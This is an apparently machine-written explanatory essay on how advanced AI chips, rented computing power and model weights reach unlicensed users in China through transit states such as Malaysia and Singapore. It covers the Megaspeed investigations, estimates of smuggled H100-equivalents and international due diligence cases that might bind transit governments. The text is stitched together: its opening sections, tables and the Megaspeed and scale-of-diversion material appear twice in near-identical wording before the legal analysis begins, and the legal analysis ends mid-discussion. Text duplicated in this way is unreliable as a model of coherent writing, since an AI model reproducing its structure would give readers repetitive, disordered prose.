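# International duties on transit countries to stop the diversion of AI chips, computing power and model weights

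## How AI chips and computing power reach unlicensed users through third countries

Advanced AI chips are processors built to train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Since October 2022, the United States has required an export licence (a government's permission for a particular transfer) to send the most powerful ones to China, and it has mostly refused to grant one. Diversion is the transfer of a controlled item, or of access to it, to a user or use that the licence did not allow. Much of it appears to run through countries that had no restrictions of their own on the chips, chiefly in Southeast Asia. These countries are called transit jurisdictions, or transit states.

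US rules grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, counting each multiply-accumulate as two. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives 15,832 TPP, the figure listed in National Law Review (2026). The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. Chips are usually shipped in servers of eight or racks of 72, so the controls cover servers too. Customers can also rent computing power over a network, using chips that stay in someone else's data centre. Model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, fit on a hard drive, and whoever holds them can run the model.

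Third countries matter because the export rules for the same chip differed by destination. Until November 2026, when Washington extended its licence requirement to five more countries, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could generally buy hardware that a company in Shenzhen could not. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review. Some of those chips serve local customers, but everyone involved has difficulty telling which ones.

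### The terms of export control

Export law cuts the journey of a chip into stages, and a state may require a permit at one stage and ignore the next.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An item leaves the country whose government licenses it | A Californian firm ships servers to a buyer in Singapore |
| Re-export | A country that has imported the item sends it abroad again | The Singapore buyer sells the servers on to Shanghai |
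| Transit | Goods pass through a territory on their way elsewhere | A cargo plane carrying servers to Hong Kong refuels in Kuala Lumpur |
| Transshipment | Goods move from one carrier to another within a territory | A crane in Port Klang lifts a container of servers from one ship to the next |
| End user | The person or company that finally uses the item | The AI developer running the servers, as opposed to the trader who ordered them |
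| Catch-all control | A permit requirement for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use or user | A dealer needs a permit for ordinary cooling pumps after learning that a weapons laboratory wants them |
| Foreign direct product rule | US law claims a foreign-made item because American technology went into making it | A Taipei assembler needs a US licence to send a server with a Taiwan-made Nvidia chip to Shanghai |

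The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the vast majority of Nvidia's chips, so US controls would miss most of the trade without the foreign direct product rule. The version of the rule for advanced computing chips applies worldwide, wherever the chips are made, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. A Malaysian reseller who has never dealt with an American can therefore break US law by sending a Taiwanese server to China.

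But the rule binds people and companies, such as the exporter, the reseller and the data-centre company, which risk prosecution in an American court or the loss of American supplies. It does not bind the government of the country that the chip passes through. Outlook India reports that Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the country does not enforce unilateral US export controls, although it will prosecute fraud and breaches of its own laws. So a shipment from Johor to Shanghai can break US law while Malaysia has no evident duty to act. What, if anything, obliges the government of a transit state to stop such a shipment, and what would lead it to comply?

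The American list also changes, which makes it awkward for another state to adopt. Washington restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. In December it announced it would allow some exports of the much stronger H200.

### Hardware, rented computing power and model weights

The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces the company to an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, created in Singapore in 2023. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed became Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, buying $4.6 billion worth.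 Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres in Malaysia. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* repeats trade records cited by the New York Times, which show that Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025.

#### Hardware sent on under false papers

Smuggling usually begins with an ordinary sale. A buyer in Southeast Asia orders servers and declares in writing that it will use them itself. After the supplier ships them, the buyer passes them to a broker, who sends them to China, sometimes under a customs declaration that misstates the goods or destination. The trade is fairly open inside China because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips whose export the United States restricts.

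US prosecutors described this sequence in October 2026 when they charged Greg Lui, the owner of a computer supplier, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers. According to Outlook India's account of the indictment, one consignment of 27 servers worth about $7.6 million went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer based in China. In a larger case from March 2026, prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that these defendants allegedly put dummy equipment in the servers' place to deceive auditors. The charges in both cases remain allegations.

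Whether such a shipment broke Malaysian law depends largely on its date. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports a statement from Malaysia's trade ministry that Speedmatrix needed no permit to bring chips into the country. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, re-export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. Sending a server with these chips out of Malaysia without a permit in August 2025 therefore broke a rule that did not exist in 2024. Giving false information to customs is a separate offence. Singapore's prosecutions similarly concern alleged lies to suppliers about who the end user would be. In both countries, then, the local offence may be a false statement, and a smuggler who told the truth before the permit rule existed might have committed no offence.

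#### Computing power rented in the third country

In the rental route, the chips stay in the third country. A data-centre company imports them for its own facility there. A Chinese customer, often through a local subsidiary, rents computing time, sends its training data and receives the results.

In March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train AI models on Nvidia chips there. Their company had done this before, with a Singapore-registered subsidiary as the data centre's tenant. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* reports that as Singapore grew stricter, the Malaysian data-centre company asked its client to register a Malaysian entity to avoid scrutiny, though the user of the chips stayed the same.

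Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion of deals. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports the findings, with the headline figure in Singapore dollars. Among the largest entries are a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 more. Both involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and both amend an existing agreement to supply computing power. Reuters found no record of who ultimately used that power or whether Chinese firms accessed it remotely. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

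Renting chips in Malaysia appears to have broken no Malaysian export rule. In mid-2025, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025), Malaysia regulated neither servers nor AI training services as dual-use technology (goods and services with both civilian and military uses). The permit requirement that followed in July covers the movement of chips, and renting a chip does not involve moving it.

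Even the American position was unclear. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use goods, barred exports of advanced chips to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not state whether that included chips whose owner merely rented them to such an entity. Many companies assumed renting was lawful, and BIS did little to correct them. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS said the 2023 wording had always covered rental. National Law Review's lawyers treat that reading with open sarcasm. If trade lawyers in the exporting state could not find the prohibition, it is hard to see how a transit state could have had a duty to enforce it in those years.

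#### Weights and model access passed on

Training produces a model file that can be moved to another country. The engineers who flew to Malaysia planned to take their finished models back to China, according to Fortune (2025), which cites the same Wall Street Journal report. Once a model is in China, its owner can run it on whatever chips are available there, so restricting exports of the training hardware serves much less purpose.

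In that case, a Chinese company had trained the model for itself. Unlicensed users may also go through third countries to reach American models that the United States has restricted. Someone there with lawful access could copy the weights, if they hold them, or let an unlicensed user work through their account. This became a practical concern for transit states on 12 June 2026, when the United States imposed controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* concludes from this that Southeast Asian governments may have to monitor access to models as well as shipments of hardware.

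Local law is weakest on model weights and remote access. Malaysia's July 2025 permit applies to chips, so its terms do not cover weights that a traveller carries on a drive, let alone a login shared over the internet. Public evidence is also limited. The Malaysian episode shows that people have planned to carry trained models across the border, but it is not an example of a restricted American model leaking through a third country.

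### What investigators have established about Megaspeed

The Information, an American technology news outlet, published the most serious allegation. It reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s with some older A100s, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. It linked Megaspeed and Speedmatrix to the network. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations, according to Outlook India.

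Bloomberg had earlier arrived at a smaller figure by comparing Megaspeed's imports with the equipment at its sites. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip at issue) by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, though the gap does not show where the missing chips are. Bloomberg's figure and The Information's total measure different things, so they cannot be added together. The Information's total exceeds everything Megaspeed is known to have imported in that period, so if it is right, a good part of the chips must have gone through other companies.

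Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it stated that inspections and reviews by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to conduct what it calls a comprehensive census of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Malaysia's trade ministry has since contradicted part of this account, saying that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared". On 10 November the minister had said that Malaysia had opened no investigation and had seen no evidence of a breach of Malaysian law, but on 13 November the ministry announced that it was investigating.

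The American inquiry began earlier, in 2024, according to the Commerce and Justice departments. BIS agents and Singaporean officers have together visited Megaspeed and questioned its then chief executive, Alice Huang. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* reports that Nvidia put the firm on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Singapore police are investigating suspected breaches of Singaporean law, and suspect that servers declared as bound for Malaysia went elsewhere.

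None of these inquiries has publicly established that Megaspeed sent hardware to China. As of mid-November 2026, neither the Malaysian nor the Singaporean investigation had found that the chips reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's equipment had left Malaysia. When the United States put the company on its trade blacklist later that month, it cited a significant risk of diversion but did not assert that any diversion had occurred.

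The closest thing to physical evidence is a rack of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang. The rack's Taiwanese assembler traced it to a shipment to an unnamed Malaysian customer. Bloomberg found the rack in loan documents but has no evidence that Megaspeed moved it there, according to LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation. On this evidence, restricted chips do reach China through Malaysian buyers, but Megaspeed's part in that is unproven.

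### The scale of diversion

Nobody counts smuggled chips at the border, so any total has to be inferred from cases that came to light. The best current estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, published in April. Its central estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing capacity of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

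Epoch based that number on two estimates. For the first, it added up the diversion cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling relies on a guess that about a quarter of diversion is detected, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%. For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each might sell, and allowed for chips that bypass those vendors. It then combined the two probability distributions, giving more weight to the first.

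The earlier estimates used similar reasoning but less evidence. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended that estimate to include 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
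|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria for ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion side | to end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale side | to end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
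| Epoch AI, combined | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined interval is narrower than either of its inputs, and Epoch acknowledges that this results from averaging them. I would trust the narrower interval more if the inputs were independent, but some of the same chips probably appear in both.

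## How AI chips and computing power reach unlicensed users through third countries

Advanced AI chips are processors built to train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Since October 2022, the United States has required an export licence (a government's permission for a particular transfer) to send the most powerful ones to China, and it has mostly refused to grant one. Diversion means moving a controlled item, or access to it, to a user or use that the licence did not allow. Much of it appears to pass through countries, chiefly in Southeast Asia, that had no restrictions of their own on the chips. These countries are called transit jurisdictions, or transit states.

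US export controls grade chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations times the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. National Law Review (2026) lists it at 15,832 TPP, which is 1,979 × 8. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. Chips usually travel inside servers of eight or racks of 72, so the controls cover servers too. Customers can also get computing power without moving any chips, by renting time over a network on machines in someone else's data centre. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. They fit on a hard drive, and anyone who holds them can run the model.

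Third countries matter because export rules for the same chip have differed by destination. Until November 2026, when Washington extended its licence requirement to five more countries, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could generally buy hardware that a company in Shenzhen could not. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review. Some of those chips serve local customers, but it is difficult to tell which.

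### The terms of export control

Export law cuts the journey of a chip into stages, and a state may require a permit at one stage and ignore the next.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An item leaves the country whose government licenses it | A Californian firm ships servers to a buyer in Singapore |
| Re-export | A country that has imported the item sends it abroad again | The Singapore buyer sells the servers on to Shanghai |
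| Transit | Goods pass through a territory on their way elsewhere | A cargo plane carrying servers to Hong Kong refuels in Kuala Lumpur |
| Transshipment | Goods move from one carrier to another within a territory | A crane in Port Klang lifts a container of servers from one ship to the next |
| End user | The person or company that finally uses the item | The AI developer running the servers, as opposed to the trader who ordered them |
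| Catch-all control | A permit requirement for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use or user | A dealer needs a permit for ordinary cooling pumps after learning that a weapons laboratory wants them |
| Foreign direct product rule | US law claims a foreign-made item because American technology went into making it | A Taipei assembler needs a US licence to send a server with a Taiwan-made Nvidia chip to Shanghai |

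The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the vast majority of Nvidia's chips, so American controls would miss most of the trade without the foreign direct product rule. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that the version of the rule for advanced computing chips applies worldwide, regardless of where the chips are made. A Malaysian reseller who has never dealt with an American can therefore break US law by sending a Taiwanese server to China.

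But the rule binds only the exporter, the reseller and the data-centre company, which risk prosecution in an American court or the loss of American supplies. It does not bind the government of the country that the chip passes through. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the country does not enforce unilateral US export controls, Outlook India reports, although it will prosecute fraud and breaches of Singapore's own laws. So a shipment from Johor to Shanghai can violate US law while Malaysia has no evident duty to act. This leaves open what, if anything, obliges the government of a transit state to stop such a shipment, and what would lead it to comply.

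The American list also changes, which makes it awkward for another state to adopt. Washington restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In December it said it would allow some exports of the much stronger H200 to China, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

### Hardware, rented computing power and model weights

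The best-known suspected case centres on Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, traces the company's origins to 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, created an offshore unit in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, cites press reports that Megaspeed became Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres in Malaysia. Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to a New York Times report on trade records cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*.

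Smuggled hardware usually starts as an ordinary sale. A buyer in Southeast Asia orders servers and signs a declaration that it will use them itself. After the supplier ships them, the buyer passes them to a broker, who sends them to China, sometimes under a customs declaration that misstates the goods or their destination. Resale within China is fairly open, because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips under US export controls.

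US prosecutors described this sequence in October 2026 when they charged Greg Lui, the owner of a computer supplier, with conspiring to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million. According to Outlook India, the indictment alleges that one consignment of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer based in China. The charges remain allegations. In a larger case in March 2026, prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The defendants allegedly faked documents and, according to BISI, used dummy equipment in place of the servers to deceive auditors.

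Whether such a shipment broke Malaysian law depends largely on its date. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports a statement by Malaysia's trade ministry that Speedmatrix needed no permit to import chips. Since July 2025, anyone who exports, re-exports, transships or transits high-performance American AI chips has needed a permit. Exporting a server without one therefore violated this rule in August 2025 but not in 2024. Giving customs false information is a separate offence. Singapore's prosecutions likewise concern alleged lies to suppliers about who the end user would be. In both countries, the local offence may turn out to be a false statement, and a re-exporter who told the truth might have committed no offence.

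In the rental route, the chips stay in the third country. A data-centre company imports them for its own facility there. A Chinese customer, often through a local subsidiary, signs a contract for computing time, sends in its training data and receives the results.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). Their company had done this before, with a Singapore-registered subsidiary as the data centre's tenant. As Singapore became stricter, the Malaysian data-centre company asked its client to register a Malaysian entity to avoid scrutiny, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. The same Chinese company was still using the chips after the tenant changed.

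Megaspeed did far more business. Reuters reviewed records of 110 of its internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion of deals. AsiaOne published the findings in *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the total in Singapore dollars. Among the largest entries are a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 more. Both involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and both amend an existing agreement to supply computing power. Reuters found nothing in the records about who ultimately used that power or whether Chinese firms accessed it remotely. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

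Renting AI chips in Malaysia appears to have broken no Malaysian export rule. In mid-2025, the country regulated neither servers nor AI training services as dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). The permit introduced that July covers the movement of chips, which renting does not involve.

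Even the American position was unclear. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use goods, barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether this included chips that the owner only rented to such an entity, and companies took renting to be lawful. In its November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS took the position that the 2023 wording had always covered rental, a reading that an article in National Law Review treats with open sarcasm. If trade lawyers in the exporting state did not see the prohibition, it is hard to argue that a transit state had a duty to enforce it in those years.

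Training a model produces a file that can be taken to another country. The engineers who flew to Malaysia planned to take their finished models back to China. Once a model is in its owner's country, the owner can run it on whatever chips are available there, and the restriction on the training hardware has lost much of its purpose.

That model was the Chinese company's own. A different problem arises when the United States restricts access to an American model. Someone in a third country with lawful access could copy the weights, if they hold them, or let an unlicensed user work through their account. This became a practical matter for transit states on 12 June 2026, when the US imposed controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* concludes that, if the trend continues, Southeast Asian governments will have to monitor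 access to models as well as shipments of hardware.

Local law offers the least protection here. Malaysia's July 2025 permit requirement covers chips, so its terms do not stop a traveller from carrying weights on a drive, let alone someone from sharing a login over the internet. The evidence is also thin. The Malaysian episode shows that people have planned to carry trained models across the border, but it did not involve a restricted American model leaking through a third country.

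### What investigators have established about Megaspeed

In the largest published allegation, the American technology news outlet The Information reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips (H100s, H200s and some older A100s) into China in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. It linked Megaspeed and Speedmatrix to that network. Outlook India notes that Reuters could not independently verify the allegations.

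Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, had earlier arrived at a smaller figure by a different method. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip at issue) by November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, though the gap does not show where they are. Adding this figure to The Information's total would be misleading because the two measure different things. The Information's total exceeds Megaspeed's known imports up to November 2025, so if it is right, much of the traffic probably went through other companies.

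Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections and reviews by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. By November 2026 it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. Malaysia's trade ministry disputes part of this account, saying that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared". On 10 November the minister had said that Malaysia had opened no investigation and had seen no evidence of a breach of Malaysian law, but on 13 November the ministry announced that it was investigating.

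The US Commerce and Justice departments say they have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. BIS agents and Singaporean officers have together visited the company and questioned Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* adds that Nvidia put the firm on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Singapore's police have been investigating suspected breaches of domestic law since October 2025.

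None of these inquiries has publicly established that Megaspeed sent hardware to China. As of mid-November 2026, neither the Malaysian nor the Singaporean investigation had found that chips reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed-related equipment had left Malaysia. When the US Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List later that month, it cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

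The closest thing to physical evidence is a rack of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang. Bloomberg found the rack in loan documents, and the rack's Taiwanese assembler traced it to a shipment to an unnamed Malaysian customer. Restricted chips sold to a Malaysian buyer therefore seem to have reached China. But LB.ua's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, states that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed moved the rack there.

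### The scale of diversion

Any total for smuggled chips is inferred from cases that came to light, because nobody counts them at the border. The best current estimate comes from an April 2026 study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's computing power and more than its lawful purchases from foreign suppliers, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at a little over 460,000.

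The institute estimated the number in two ways. First, it added up the diversion cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which totaled roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, based on a guess that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Second, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each might sell, and allowed for chips that bypass those vendors. It then combined the two distributions, giving more weight to the first.

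Earlier estimates relied on similar reasoning but less evidence. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended that figure to cover 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
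| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria, as Epoch AI reports it | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion side | to end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale side | to end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

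The combined interval is narrower than either of its inputs because it averages them, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The extra precision would be more convincing if the inputs were independent, but some of the same chips probably appear in both. The Super Micro allegations (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000) make up nearly nine-tenths of the diversion count. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China, though other passages imply that at least half did. The model allows Megaspeed's contribution to be zero, which seems right for now. On the other hand, nothing in the database is as large as The Information's figure of 240,000 chips.

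Customs statistics give a rough independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to a September 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce such a gap if exporters disguised the goods when they left Malaysia and importers, who were breaking no Chinese law, declared them in China. But two countries' trade figures often differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling, and the totals cannot be traced to specific chips. C4ADS counted only shipments it could identify in trade data, so its figures are a very low minimum. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

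The 660,000 figure does not include rented computing power. Megaspeed's $13.3 billion of deals suggests that the amounts could be large, but that total combines contracts with deposits, loans and linked transactions. It also includes about $300 million of cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). It is still unknown how much of that computing power Chinese developers used.

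## What general international law already requires and permits

US export rules bind companies, so any duty on the Malaysian or Singaporean government has to come from international law. Treaties create most such duties. The UN Security Council has created a few, including the duty under Resolution 1540 to control items useful for weapons of mass destruction. Customary international law, the body of practices that states generally follow and accept as legally required, binds even states that have signed no treaty. It has no rule about chips, but its old rule against letting people use a state's territory to harm other states is the most likely source of any duty a transit state may already have.

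### The due diligence cases

Lawyers call this a due diligence duty. The state must take reasonable steps to prevent a harm, and it can meet the duty even if the harm occurs. An early example is *Trail Smelter* (1941), which arose after a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, gave off sulphur dioxide that damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. The arbitral tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal made Canada answer for a private company's conduct, and a duty covering chip dealers would likewise have to make Malaysia answer for theirs. But the harm in *Trail Smelter* was physical and occurred on American soil, and Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for earlier damage.

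The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, stated the rule much more broadly a few years later. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. In its *Judgment of 9 April 1949*, the ICJ could not determine who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known of them and had warned nobody. The Court reasoned that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

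Transit states can learn from how the Court established that Albania knew about the mines. Control of territory did not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof. But a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory. It cannot simply plead ignorance and, up to a point, must show how it used the means it had to find out. Because a victim state cannot investigate on another state's territory, it may rely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. The Court sent experts to the site, who found that observers on the coast could see and hear a blacked-out boat on a moonless night.

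The ICJ considered what a state must do once it knows of a danger in a case under the Genocide Convention, which Bosnia brought against Serbia in 1993, alleging genocide across Bosnia. The Court found genocide proven only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men in July 1995. According to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, Serbia had given those forces considerable military and financial support. Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes* explains that the duty to prevent genocide is one of conduct, so a state breaches it only by manifestly failing to take the measures within its power. The duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, and how much it must do depends on its capacity to influence those who might commit genocide. The Court found that Serbia had breached this duty by failing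 to use its influence, but awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian action would have averted the massacre. It also warned that its reasoning applied to the Genocide Convention and not to every duty of prevention.

The most recent authority is the ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court confirmed that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment across borders, and that they owe it to the international community as a whole, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. The Court included the conduct of private actors within a state's jurisdiction or effective control in the scope of its inquiry. The diligence it expects under the Paris Agreement varies with each state's capabilities, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The opinion makes it harder to dismiss due diligence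 as an outdated rule from cases about smelters and minefields. But the opinion concerns the environment, and the Court recalled that it cannot anticipate the law before lawmakers have laid it down. A lawyer arguing for a duty on chips would have to show that the general rule already covers them.

### Applying the duty to a shipment and a rented cluster

Together, these cases require knowledge, the capacity to act, infringement of another state's right, and serious harm. Suppose a crate of Nvidia servers leaves Port Klang for Shanghai, and a data centre in Johor rents a cluster (a large group of chips linked to work together) to a Chinese AI developer.

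The relevant fact about the crate is its destination, which the shipping papers may conceal. A customs officer cannot work out from general press coverage of smuggling which crate to open. But if Washington sent Malaysia a message naming the consignment, the buyer and the suspected recipient, then under *Corfu Channel* Malaysia could not reply by claiming ignorance, and it might have to describe the inquiries it had made. The government knows that the data centre housing the cluster exists and can learn who the tenant is. It will have much more difficulty discovering what the tenant is computing, which even the operator may not know.

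A government's capacity to act also differs between chips and computing power. Customs can hold a crate of chips only until it leaves, but the cluster stays in Johor, where the government can order the operator to cut off a tenant months after the contract began. Malaysia might object that it has no statute for this, since its July 2025 permit covers only the movement of chips. In the *Alabama* case of 1872, an arbitral tribunal rejected a similar argument from Britain, holding that weak domestic laws did not excuse its lack of diligence. British shipyards had built vessels for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, including the *Alabama*, which left Liverpool unarmed and took on its guns in the Azores. The case resembles the chip trade because the ship left port as an apparently civilian product, but Britain had agreed by treaty to the standard that the tribunal applied.

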